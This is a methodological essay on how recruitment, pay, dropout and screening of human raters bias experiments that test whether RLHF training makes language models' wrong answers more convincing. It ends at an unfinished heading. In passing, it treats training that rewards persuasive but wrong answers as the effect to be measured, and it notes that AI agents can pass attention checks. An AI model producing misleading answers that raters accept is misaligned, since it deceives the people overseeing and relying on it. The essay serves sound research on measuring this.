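People on a crowdwork platform pick tasks from short listings, which show little more than a title, a payment and an estimated time. Small changes to a listing can change who responds. In *Framing Effect*, August, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) tested different slogans for five studies on LabintheWild, a website for experiments with unpaid volunteers, and followed 2,670 participants. For some studies, a slogan that offered a comparison with other people attracted almost 9% more participants than one about supporting science. Slogans that promised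 self-knowledge attracted more people who were bored, and August and colleagues cite earlier research in which bored participants were more likely to quit or ignore instructions. The slogans made no significant difference to participants' age or gender, so checking only those traits would not have revealed the change in who signed up.

The topic can have a similar effect. In *Assessing Self-Selection Bias as a Function of Experiment Title and Description*, Sutton and Edlund varied the emotion that a study's description focused on, and people who completed the negative version reported more negative feelings. *Recruitment strategies bias sampling and shape replicability* (2024) reports that the recruitment method affected participants' motivations and sometimes whether a replication of an earlier study succeeded.

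A feedback experiment called "Can you catch a chatbot lying?" would probably attract people who think they can, and it would make everyone else wary. The title "Judge 40 short answers" reveals less about the experiment's purpose. August and colleagues recommend rotating several slogans to attract people with different motives. If the researcher also records which title each rater saw, a large difference between titles in the measured change suggests that sign-up is affecting the result.

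Bored or careless raters make differences between models look smaller. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model this for chatbot users who choose between two answers to their own question. Let p be the share of people who would prefer model A's answer, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who judges properly:

chance of choosing A = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

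If p is 70%, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time, while a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it only 54% of the time. Cai and Li point out that it may be impossible to tell from the clicks alone which of the two quantities is low. Fully attentive users with a 60% preference for A would produce the same clicks as users with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a 100% preference. Two experiments comparing the same models could therefore report different preferences just because one experiment's advertisement attracted more inattentive users.

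### Pay, timing and experience

Paying raters per answer rewards speed. At $0.30 per answer, someone who reads each answer for 90 seconds earns $12 an hour, and someone who skims it in 20 seconds earns $54. Skimmers have more reason to sign up, and each can submit 360 ratings in two hours, compared with 80 for a careful reader. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But Mechanical Turk workers, whom they paid per task, worked much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

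Hourly pay favours slower readers, but it can also attract people who stretch out the work. For an experiment, the best compromise is probably to pay a fixed amount for a fixed batch of ratings, with the amount based on how long careful raters took in a pilot. Skimmers still earn more per hour, but they can't submit more ratings than other raters.

The time of day a task is posted also affects who takes it. Casey and colleagues (2017), in *Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers*, found small but important demographic differences by time of day, and between people who joined early and late in data collection. The day of the week hardly mattered. These differences would matter little in an experiment that compares two models using ratings collected at the same time. They are a bigger problem if researchers collect ratings of the old model in March and the new one in June, or reuse old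 ratings as a baseline.

Bai and colleagues found that scores from their model comparisons were closer together than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text. They also thought that the mix of workers might have changed, or that workers' expectations might have changed because they had mostly been talking to better models before this comparison.

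On Mechanical Turk, a small group of highly experienced workers does a large share of the studies. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, examined records from a company that helps researchers run studies on the platform. The most active 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of the tasks, while the 72.4% of workers with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks did only 12.3%. The average worker in the first group took about 44 times as many tasks as the average worker in the second.

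Researchers cause some of this imbalance through their own rules. Many admit only workers who have completed at least 100 tasks, which excludes about 35% of the workforce. Robinson and colleagues found that they could recruit people who had completed fewer than 50 tasks without lowering data quality.

Experienced workers score higher on a well-known test of careful reasoning, presumably in part because they have seen its trick questions before. Feedback experiments often use public question sets, so regular participants may remember some answers. Remembering them would lower the false positive rate for both models and might hide a change that new raters would show. Whether to recruit newcomers depends on the target population. Newcomers better represent ordinary users, but experienced workers are more like the annotators who supply training data, who also have a lot of practice.

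### People who are drawn to AI

People who volunteer to judge a chatbot have probably used one, and they may trust it more than most people do. A survey comparison suggests that a platform's users as a whole already differ from the public in this way, before they choose a task. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis asked the same questions about AI of 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific's "representative sample" option and 1,099 from panels that matched the census on six traits (*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, 2026).

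In the Prolific sample, 64% of participants had had a conversation with an AI, compared with 29% in the other sample, and 16% had no experience of AI or robots, compared with 48%. The Prolific participants also saw less risk in AI. Chatbot use has spread since 2024, so the gap in experience has probably narrowed.

The direction of the resulting error in a feedback experiment is hard to predict. Raters who see less risk in AI may also trust it more, which would lead them to accept more wrong answers. But experience may help raters notice a model's habits, as it helped the freelancers who spotted machine-written articles in the study by Russell and colleagues. Weighting is unlikely to remove the error, because Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in demographics, politics and contact with AI did not reliably explain the gaps in attitudes between their samples.

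A more direct approach is to ask raters, before they see any outputs, how much they trust chatbots, and then compare the measured change for trusting and distrustful raters. If the change is about the same in both groups, having too many trusting raters has little effect on the overall result.

In some studies, people decide whether to take part based on the effect the researcher wants to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. For each task, it chose at random whether the programmer could use AI. More programmers than before declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The programmers and tasks that AI would speed up most were therefore more likely to be missing, so METR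 thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably too low. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks made the problem worse.

Raters in a feedback experiment don't know their own measured change, but they can decide whether to take part based on something close to it, such as whether they enjoy checking facts. A rule against outside tools could also put off people who normally look things up.

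### When a few people do most of the rating

If raters can do as much as they like, a few of them usually supply most of the data. Bai and colleagues got about 80% of their data from roughly 20 crowdworkers. They then built their list of regular workers from this group, judging them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Workers who had done more were therefore more likely to be invited to continue.

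The work was also unevenly divided in a second Anthropic project, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attempts from 324 crowdworkers, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. Both projects are several years old, and developers now also employ full-time annotators, whose workloads may be more even. But workloads were also unequal in the Icelandic annotation project *Hotter and Colder*, which suggests that the pattern persists where people choose how much to do.

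Concentration makes a result less certain than the number of raters suggests. When researchers average over all ratings, each rater's weight is their share of the ratings. If raters differ from one another with a standard deviation of s, those differences contribute s² × (sum of squared shares) to the variance of the average. With n equally busy raters, the same contribution is s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

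effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

Suppose 20 of 200 raters supply 80% of the ratings and the other 180 supply the remaining 20%, with ratings split equally within each group. Each busy rater's share is 0.04, and each of the others has about 0.0011. The squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04² + 180 × 0.0011² ≈ 0.0322, so the effective number of raters is 1 divided by 0.0322, or about 31. If the standard deviation between raters is 20 points, the margin of error from those differences is about 7 points, compared with about 3 if all 200 raters were equally busy.

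The same calculation gives an upper limit for the two Anthropic projects. When 20 people supply 80% of the data, the effective number of raters is at most about 31, even if hundreds of others supply the rest. The limit for Ganguli and colleagues is about 77. The real figures are lower, because the busiest workers will not have contributed equally. Researchers who have the ratings can calculate the exact number in one line of code, and they should report it next to the number of raters.

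A low effective number of raters indicates only that the result is noisier, but the average also shifts if busy raters differ from the others. Suppose the 20 busy raters, who give 80% of the ratings, show a measured change of 10 points and the other 180 show 20. The average over ratings is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points, and the average over people is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The average over ratings is the relevant figure for a claim about what a reward model would learn from these data, because reward models are normally trained without regard to who gave each rating. A claim about how people respond to the model should use the average over people.

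Busy raters could be better or worse than others, since someone who has judged 500 answers may have learned where a model tends to go wrong or may have stopped reading to the end. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better than others at provoking harmful replies. When they repeated their analysis with controls for unusually prolific and unusually effective workers, the main results did not change significantly. This check takes little work and makes a result much more convincing when a few people produced most of the data. Only 115 of the 324 workers completed the demographic survey, and because it was anonymous, the researchers could not link its answers to the workers' attempts.

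A simple way to keep a few people from doing most of the rating is to give everyone the same fixed batch and let nobody take a second one. Recruitment then takes longer and costs more, because each new person needs instructions and practice.

When a few raters have supplied most of the ratings, researchers can calculate the change for each rater and average those changes. This works poorly if most raters judged very few answers. Someone who judged two wrong answers from each model can only show a change of −100, −50, 0, 50 or 100 percentage points, and 180 such people add a lot of noise. A mixed model, which estimates the variation between raters separately from the noise within each rater's ratings, is a reasonable compromise. It gives busy raters more weight than the others, but much less than their share of the ratings.

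### How dropout creates false effects

Random assignment makes two groups of raters comparable at the start. If one group has a harder or duller task, different kinds of people may leave each group, and the raters who remain are no longer comparable. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, showed how easily this can produce false results in online experiments.

In one demonstration that Collins describes in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, participants wrote about their feelings on either eyeliner or aftershave and then reported their weight. The eyeliner group reported weighing about 23 pounds less. Many people had quit on seeing the task, leaving 43% women in the eyeliner group and 30% in the aftershave group. If women weigh about 30 pounds less than men, that imbalance accounts for only about 4 of the 23 pounds. The rest presumably reflects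 chance or other differences between the people who stayed.

A more realistic demonstration asked 198 people to state their position on gun control twice, and asked half of them to write an explanation of it in between. Of those asked to write, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody left the other group. The writers who finished were therefore more supportive of gun restrictions than the other group, which could be mistaken for evidence that explaining their views had changed their minds.

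In an invented example, half of 100 writers support gun control at the start, then 27 opponents and nine supporters leave. Support among the remaining 64 is 64%, an apparent rise of 14 points, although nobody has changed their mind. Zhou and Fishbach could detect the uneven dropout in their study because they had asked for people's positions before the writing task.

A more worrying possibility for feedback experiments is that careful people leave and careless ones stay. *Data Replicada #6* (Joe and Leif, 2020), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, describes a replication of a marketing study. One group wrote about three things they had done in the past week, and the other about three times when resources were scarce. Far more people quit the scarcity task. Among those who stayed in it, 23.4% wrote senseless answers, compared with 11.1% in the other group.

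Joe and Leif suspect that honest participants struggled to think of three examples and gave up, while dishonest ones typed anything and carried on. The scarcity group then appeared to rely less on price when judging the quality of computer monitors, as the original study had found. People who had written sensible answers showed no sign of the effect. Joe knew which group each answer came from when he classified them, although most cases were obvious. The original researchers replied that the share of poor answers did not differ between groups in their own data, so the explanation may apply only to the replication.

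Training with RLHF could create the same kind of imbalance if it makes a model's answers longer or harder to check. Suppose training makes the answers longer but no more misleading, careful raters accept 30% of wrong answers from either model, and careless raters accept every answer. If careless raters make up 11.1% of those who finish with the old model and 23.4% of those who finish with the new one, as in the marketing replication, the false positive rates are 37.8% and 46.4%. The measured rate rises by almost 9 points without any exploitation by the new model.

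Dropout can also make the measured change too small. Long answers may drive out people who want quick money, leaving more careful raters. If the old model's answers are clumsy and tedious, more people may instead leave the group rating those answers.

### Why the design matters

Dropout distorts results most when each rater sees outputs from only one model, because the difference between the two groups then includes any difference between the people who stayed in them. When every rater judges both models in mixed order, someone who leaves is missing from both sides of the comparison. In the example above, the careless raters would approve everything from both models, so they could not create a false difference between them. Dropout could still make the remaining raters unrepresentative, as selective sign-up can.

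Having each rater judge both models no longer protects the comparison if raters can skip individual answers. The programmers in METR's experiment each had tasks with AI and tasks without, yet some were less likely to finish the tasks without AI, and one finished none of them. A feedback experiment with a skip button has the same weakness, because raters may skip the new model's longest answers and judge only its short ones. Mixing the order of the two models' answers also helps, because if one model's answers all came first, raters who left halfway would have judged only that model.

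### Lee's bounds

Sometimes each rater must see only one model, for instance because both models give nearly identical answers and raters would notice the repetition. If more people then leave one group than the other, the researcher can calculate how far dropout could have shifted the result. Lee developed a widely applicable method for this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009), while studying Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Finishing a feedback experiment corresponds to having a job in Lee's study.

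Suppose 100 raters start in each of two groups, one judging the model before RLHF and the other judging it after. In the first group, 90 finish, with an average false positive rate of 40%. In the second, 75 finish, with an average of 60%. A naive comparison of the raters who finish gives an increase of 20 percentage points.

Lee assumes that the choice of model affects dropout in only one direction, which here means that everyone who would finish with the new model would also finish with the old one. The 90 finishers in the first group therefore include about 75 people who would have finished in either group and about 15 who would have left if they had judged the new model. To compare the same kind of people in both groups, the researcher would have to remove those 15, but cannot identify them. The share to remove is the difference in completion rates divided by the higher rate: (0.90 − 0.75)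 / 0.90 = 1/6, or 15 of the 90.

The bounds come from the two most extreme possibilities:

- The 15 are the raters with the lowest false positive rates, averaging 10%. Without them the first group's average is (90 × 40 − 15 × 10) / 75 = 46%, and the measured change is 14 points.
- The 15 are the raters with the highest rates, averaging 70%. Without them the average is (90 × 40 − 15 × 70) / 75 = 34%, and the measured change is 26 points.

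The measured change therefore lies between 14 and 26 points, before allowing for chance. This range applies only to people who would finish with either model, here about 75 of every 100 who start. It excludes people who would leave because of the new model's answers, though they may matter a good deal to the researcher.

The data on completion and ratings cannot prove that being assigned one model rather than the other only raises, or only lowers, each rater's chance of dropping out. For example, 20 people might leave each group, but careful raters leave the new model's group because its answers are long, while skimmers leave the old model's group because its answers are clumsy. Because the completion rates are equal, Lee's method removes nobody and returns the naive result, which is wrong. When completion rates are equal, Lee suggests comparing the finishers' background traits across the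 two groups. A clear difference is a warning sign, but similar traits are only weak reassurance, because the groups may differ in something that nobody recorded.

Researchers who doubt the assumption can use wider bounds. Lee describes an approach by Zhang and Rubin that trims both groups and works only if the completion rates add up to more than 100%. With rates of 90% and 75%, at least 65 of every 100 people would finish whichever group they were in, so the researcher removes 25 of the 90 finishers in the first group and 10 of the 75 in the second. Suppose that the 25 lowest rates in the first group average 14% and the 25 highest average 66%, and that the 10 lowest in the second group average 27.5% and the 10 highest 92.5%. The first group's average is then between 30% and 50%, the second's is between 55% and 65%, and the change is between 5 and 35 points.

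An even simpler method is to assume that every missing rater had a false positive rate of 0% or 100%, whichever is worse for the conclusion. The first group's average then lies between 36% and 46%, and the second group's between 45% and 70%.

| Method | Assumption about dropout | Whom the result describes | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison | Leavers would have judged like finishers in their group | Everyone who started | 20 |
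| Lee's bounds | One direction only | People who would finish with either model | 14 to 26 |
| Trimming both groups | None | People who would finish with either model | 5 to 35 |
| Filling in 0% or 100% | None | Everyone who started | −1 to 34 |

Filling in extreme values was of little use for Job Corps, where the estimated effect on wages ranged from −75% to +80%. The method works better here because a false positive rate must lie between 0% and 100%, and because fewer people are missing. It is a sensible first check for a feedback experiment, because if the range stays above zero, dropout alone cannot explain the rise. In this example the range extends slightly below zero, so the conclusion that training increased the false positive rate depends on an assumption about who left.

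### Keeping raters and recording who leaves

Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout in another experiment by telling people beforehand how much it mattered that they finish and having them write out a promise to answer open-ended questions. But even when dropout falls, it can still differ between tasks. Joe and Leif warned half of 2,101 participants about a tedious vowel-counting exercise, asked whether they wanted to continue, and made them do it before assigning anyone to one of two writing tasks. Far fewer of these participants quit later, but many more still quit the scarcity task than the other one.

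A better preliminary task might resemble the part of the study that makes people leave. In a feedback experiment, every rater could judge two of the longest answers before random assignment. Raters who dislike long answers would then mostly leave before being assigned to a group, which would narrow the sample but keep the comparison between groups fair.

Raters should be paid equally for equal effort. Bai and colleagues raised the pay for working with one type of model after workers told them it was slower. Researchers who pay a fixed amount per batch can raise the payment for batches with the slower model or make those batches shorter. Shortening the new model's answers is riskier, because their length may be part of what makes them persuasive.

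Many survey tools export only completed responses by default, so researchers need to set up the record of dropout in advance. For every person who starts, it should include the advertisement they saw, the time they joined, their group, the time spent on each answer, the last answer they opened and its length, and any ratings they gave before leaving. A short practice test before random assignment is especially useful, because it provides the same information about leavers and finishers. For the example above, the record might look like this:

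| | Model before RLHF | Model after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
| Finished the first ten answers | 96 | 85 |
| Finished all answers | 90 | 75 |
| Average practice score of finishers | 74% | 70% |
| Average practice score of leavers | 64% | 82% |

Both groups had an average practice score of 73% at the start. The weaker raters left the old-model group, while the stronger raters left the new-model group, mostly within the first ten answers. If people who do well in practice also accept fewer wrong answers, the 15 extra finishers in the old-model group are probably among its more careful raters. The measured change for people who would finish with either model is then likely closer to 14 points than to 26.

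## Screening raters and checking their attention

Researchers can use a practice test to exclude raters as well as to learn who drops out. Many studies exclude some paid participants for carelessness or lack of skill. This usually makes the data less noisy, but it also changes who is in the sample, and some common screens remove people because of the same trait that a feedback experiment measures.

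### Seven kinds of screen

| Screen | When it applies | What it detects | Who else it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-rate threshold | Before sign-up | Workers with a record of rejected work | Newcomers |
| Qualification test | Before the main task | Lack of skill or knowledge | People who resemble ordinary users |
| Instructional check | Before or during the task | People who don't read instructions | Honest people whose attention lapsed |
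| Comprehension question | Before or during the task | People who skimmed or misunderstood a text | People working in a second language |
| Seeded item with a gold label | During the task | Careless rating or, with harder items, poor judgement | Credulous raters |
| Agreement with researchers | Before or during the task | Raters who apply the guidelines differently | Raters who notice what the researchers missed |
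| Speed limit | Usually during analysis | People who cannot have read the answer | Fast readers |

A worker's approval rate is the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. The platform can enforce a minimum rate before anyone takes the task, so this screening costs almost nothing, but a high rate shows only that earlier clients were satisfied.

Instructional checks differ in how openly they test people. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of several kinds. In a blunt check, people are told to select "Slightly disagree" from a list of seven options, so someone who clicks at random still passes one time in seven. In a trap question, the instruction is hidden in a paragraph about leisure activities, so anyone who skims it will tick the activities they enjoy. In a seriousness check, people say whether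 researchers should use their data and are promised full payment either way.

The Association for Psychological Science suggests catching people who say yes to everything by asking about something impossible, such as a meal at a fictional restaurant. In a feedback experiment, the researcher can similarly mix in seeded items, which are answers that already have a gold label. An answer to a different question works well, because anyone who reads it should reject it. A plausible answer with a subtle error tests the rater's judgement rather than attention.

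*Measuring Attentiveness in Self-Administered Surveys* (Berinsky, Frydman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct measures of attention, such as instructional checks, from indirect ones, such as response times. Short response times don't always indicate inattention. A rater who finds an absurd claim in the first line of an answer can reasonably reject it after five seconds. Deleting every rating made in under 20 seconds removes these correct rejections and raises the false positive rate.

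AI agents can now pass the standard checks, as the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025.

### How OpenAI selected its labellers, and a newer case

The screening of raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is among the best documented. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI. They screened for people who could recognise harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

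Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank several model outputs by overall quality, then compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two tests and a writing score of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. No test directly measured whether a candidate could catch a factual error stated confidently, although the quality rankings probably reflected some of this skill.

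To find out whether the results depended on the screened labellers, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and produced no training data. They also strongly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labellers, so screening does not seem to have made the raters more consistent.

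This is good evidence that the preference for InstructGPT was not limited to the screened group. It is weaker evidence that the raters judged correctly, because both groups could have preferred the same wrong answers. High agreement doesn't rule this out, since two raters who approve everything agree 100% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and used the models to predict the preferences of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose ratings had been used in training. The small drop suggests that the reward models learned more than the quirks of individual labellers. But if all five groups had passed the same screening, as seems likely, the test could not reveal an error that the screening had caused them all to share.

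Other developers have used similar criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that select the labellers who agree most with researchers as "super raters". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the training method, notes that even after screening, agreement can stay low among labellers and between labellers and researchers.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy. They admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%, and on Mechanical Turk they also required at least 100 approved tasks. They still suspected most of their Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model to write answers, so a strict approval threshold can't replace checks within the study.

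### Screening for reading or for judgement

If researchers exclude raters for accepting wrong answers, the false positive rate partly reflects that exclusion rule. Checking whether raters read the material is safer, because it mainly removes people whose ratings have little to do with the answers.

The invented pool of 70% careful raters, 20% credulous raters and 10% who approve everything shows how much the choice of screen can matter. Suppose for now that everyone in the pool takes part.

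| Raters kept | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 43 | 59.5 | 16.5 |
| All except those who approve everything | 36.7 | 55 | 18.3 |
| Careful raters only | 30 | 45 | 15 |

A mild screen removes only the people who approve everything. Careful raters are then 70 of the remaining 90 and credulous raters are 20, so the rate before training is (70 × 30 + 20 × 60) / 90 = 36.7%. The rate after training is 55%, and the measured change rises to 18.3 points because the excluded people could not show any change. A strict screen also removes the credulous raters, who show the largest change, and the measured change falls to 15 points. If a paper says only that it "excluded low-quality raters", readers cannot tell whether the exclusions raised or lowered the measured change.

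The right screen depends on the target population. If some of the people who supply training data approve everything, a study of what RLHF rewards should keep such raters, and 16.5 is the correct figure. For a claim about users who read the answers, 18.3 is correct. The 15-point figure applies only to careful people, so presenting it as a result about people in general understates the problem.

Screening can also interact with sign-up. In the self-selected sample from this pool, people who approve everything made up 20% and credulous raters only 10%, and the measured change was 13.5 points. The mild screen raised this to 16.9, close to the true 16.5 for the whole pool. The match is a coincidence, because the screened rates of 33.8% and 50.6% are both about 9 points too low and the errors nearly cancel in the difference.

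Even a check that raters are reading can remove credulous people if the rule is too strict. Suppose every rater sees three nonsense answers. People who approve everything accept all three, while careful raters mistakenly accept each one 5% of the time and credulous raters 15% of the time. Excluding raters after one mistake removes 14% of the careful raters and 39% of the credulous ones, and the measured change is 17.5 points. Excluding them only after two mistakes removes less than 1% and about 6%, and the measured change is 18.2 points, almost what a perfect screen would give. The lenient rule is better here, although someone who answers by coin flip has a 50% chance of passing.

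Excluding raters for their performance on real items can also bias the results, even if all raters are equally good. Suppose every rater has a 50% chance of accepting any wrong answer, and the researcher excludes anyone who accepts three or more of four seeded wrong answers. The remaining raters accepted an average of 1.45 of the four, or 36%, but only because they were lucky. They will accept 50% of later wrong answers on average. If the seeded answers come from the new model and count toward its false positive rate, the exclusion rule makes the model look less misleading than it is. Ratings used to decide who stays in the study should therefore not count toward the result.

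Screening raters by their agreement with the majority is risky for a similar reason. If a persuasive wrong answer convinces 60% of raters, the 40% who caught the error disagree with the majority. A rule that removes frequent dissenters could remove some of the best raters, particularly once training has made the model's wrong answers more convincing.

### Whether inattentive raters hide real effects

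The case for excluding inattentive people is that they dilute real effects. Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2019) note that inattentive people add noise, weaken correlations and make null findings more likely. In the invented pool, including the people who approve everything lowers the measured change from 18.3 points to 16.5.

*Being Careful with Conjoints* (2024) argues that the same bias toward zero probably affects experiments in which people compare profiles that vary in many details. Raters who compare two long answers have at least as much to read, so this bias may affect feedback experiments too.

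The practical benefit of excluding inattentive respondents is less clear. Lundmark and colleagues examined 66 data collections with 194,433 respondents, from a project that repeatedly tested 20 newly discovered experimental effects between 2015 and 2019. About 40% of respondents failed an attention check. Excluding them raised the average effect from 0.05 to 0.06. The number of statistically significant effects stayed at 57 of 66, because two effects gained significance and two lost it.

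The people who failed were evidently paying some attention. Their average effect was 0.02, but 22 of the effects were still significant in the expected direction, while five were significant in the opposite direction. Justin Sulik, a psychologist, told the Association for Psychological Science that someone who is trying hard can still have a momentary lapse, and that one lapse doesn't make the rest of their data poor.

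Excluding 40% of a sample also widens the margin of error by about 29%, since 1/√0.6 ≈ 1.29. The effect must then grow by 29% to be as easy to detect as before, but a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 is only 20%. These averages are rounded, so the exact balance is uncertain, but the exclusions probably gained little. A perfect screen in the invented pool would do better, widening the margin by about 5% and increasing the measured change by 11%. Losses can also be much higher than 40%, and *Attention by design* (2017) reports that checks removed 70% or more of participants in some samples.

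The type of check seems to matter. In the data from Lundmark and colleagues, people who passed a blunt check showed clearly larger effects than people who failed it, but passing or failing a trap question made no difference. Manipulation checks, which are questions about which version of the experiment people saw, best separated strong from weak responders. But they are also among the riskiest checks to use for exclusion, because the version people saw can affect whether they pass.

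### Exclusions after raters have seen the answers

If the models' outputs affected what raters did, excluding raters for what they did can undo random assignment, just as uneven dropout can. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that the resulting bias can have any direction and size. They found that 46.7% of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had selected or adjusted their data using something the treatment might have affected. About a quarter of the 75 had dropped people or analysed subgroups on that basis.

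An experiment on Mechanical Turk demonstrated the problem. Participants read a short biography of a Colorado judge, Allison Eid, and half of them also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This information reduced support for keeping Eid in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who saw themselves as ideologically close to Eid, it appeared to increase support by 0.26 points.

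The apparent increase arose because researchers measured closeness to Eid after the endorsement, which had made Eid seem more conservative. So people who felt close to Eid after reading about Trump were more conservative than those who felt close to Eid without reading about Trump. The groups being compared differed in ideology, even though researchers had assigned the biographies at random.

The same thing can happen in a feedback experiment in which each rater sees only one model. Suppose each group has 70 readers, who accept 30% of wrong answers from either the old or the new model, and 30 skimmers, who accept 90%. Both groups have a false positive rate of 48%, so training has not changed it. The researcher then asks a question about the last answer and excludes everyone who gets the question wrong. All the readers pass. The old model's answers are short, so 20 of the 30 skimmers pass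 as well, but only five pass after the new model's long answers. Among the remaining raters, the false positive rate is 43% for the old model and 34% for the new one, so training appears to have made the model 9 points less misleading.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that the exclusion can bias the comparison even when the same share of raters fails in each group. If 20 people fail in each group, but they are skimmers in the old model's group and tired readers in the new model's group, the rates among the remaining raters become 37.5% and 52.5%, and the researcher would report a 15-point increase that does not exist.

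Exclusions can also weaken a true finding. Aronow and colleagues repeated an experiment on public support for nuclear strikes. The original experiment had excluded people who misreported how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones. In the repeat, some participants read that the advantage was moderate but remembered it as large. The original rule would have excluded them, although misremembering the advantage was part of how they responded to the text. The main finding was stronger when everyone was included.

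When every rater judges both models, excluding whole people doesn't create such false differences, and neither does dropout, but excluding single ratings still can. A careful reader might need 25 seconds for the old model's short answers and 90 for the new model's long ones. A minimum of 30 seconds per answer would then delete careful ratings of the old model but keep ratings from people who skimmed the new model's answers in 40 seconds. If a speed limit is necessary, it makes more sense to base it on time per word in a practice batch and to exclude whole people rather than single ratings.

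### Age, education and language

PoliSciData, summarising a 2019 study by Alvarez and colleagues, reports that people who failed attention checks were disproportionately young and less educated. They also answered faster and made less consistent choices. Li (2022), who worked on that study, concludes that ignoring inattention gives a biased picture of political attitudes and behaviour. But Rettig and Blom (2024) warn that removing inattentive people is also likely to leave a biased sample.

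Keeping careless answers can distort what young people appear to think, while removing them can leave too few young people in the sample. Suppose half of the raters are under 35, and 30% of them fail a check, compared with 10% of older raters. Removing everyone who fails lowers the younger group's share from 50% to about 44%. If the measured change is 20 points for younger raters and 12 for older ones, the average drops from 16 to 15.5. That error is small, and weighting by age would remove it if the younger raters who failed would have shown the same change as those who passed. Their change may well have been different, because the check separates raters by how they read.

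According to the Association for Psychological Science, Litman and colleagues at CloudResearch interviewed problem respondents by video and found that some were abroad and spoke little or no English. A comprehension question in English would rightly exclude such respondents from a study of American users.

Some of the people who supply training data work in a second language. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three-quarters were under 35, and most had a degree. A diligent annotator working in a second language might miss an instruction buried in a chatty paragraph and still judge answers well. For a study of annotators, a plainly worded question about the content of an answer is therefore a fairer test of attention than a hidden instruction.

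Researchers can also reduce inattention without excluding anyone. Rettig and Blom recommend shorter questions, so that people with different backgrounds and abilities read them properly. Sulik suggests asking an honest friend to take the study first and say whether it is frustrating or boring. In a feedback experiment, it is safer to shorten the instructions and the batch than the answers.

### Fixing the rules in advance

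It is safest to exclude raters before assigning them to a model. Aronow and colleagues show that excluding people based on a check done before assignment keeps the comparison valid for those who pass. The result then applies only to those people, so the check should be no stricter than the target population requires.

Testing raters before an experiment can affect its results, because an early measurement can change how people react to the treatment (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*). A practice test that asks raters to find errors leads them to expect errors, which could make them more suspicious than working annotators normally are. A neutral reading check should have less of this effect. For example, every rater could read the same practice answer and say what it recommends, then rate a short warm-up batch that includes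 three answers to the wrong question.

Before collecting any data, the researcher should write down the exact rule for excluding raters, such as excluding anyone who accepts two or more of the three nonsense answers. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to try several rules and keep the one that gives the most interesting result. In the invented pool, the measured change ranges from 15 to 18.3 points depending only on which screen is used.

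The results should include the change for everyone who took part, the change for those who passed the check, and the number of people each rule excluded. This comparison is possible only if some or all of the people who fail the check continue to the main task, and it is worth paying for them in at least a random subset of the study. If the two results are close, whether to exclude people hardly matters for that experiment. If they differ, the researcher can say which population each result describes.

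Some problems only appear during the main task, such as a rater who starts well and then approves 30 answers in a row. The main analysis should still include that person, but a second analysis can leave them out. If each rater saw only one model, the researcher can bound the second result by trimming each group, as with dropout. In the version by Aronow and colleagues, the share to trim from each group is the sum of the other groups' failure rates divided by the group's own pass rate. With two models and a failure rate of 20% in each group, that is 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter of the ratings in each. With five models at the same failure rate, it is 0.8 / 0.8, which trims everyone, so the false positive rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

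## How often raters let a language model do the work

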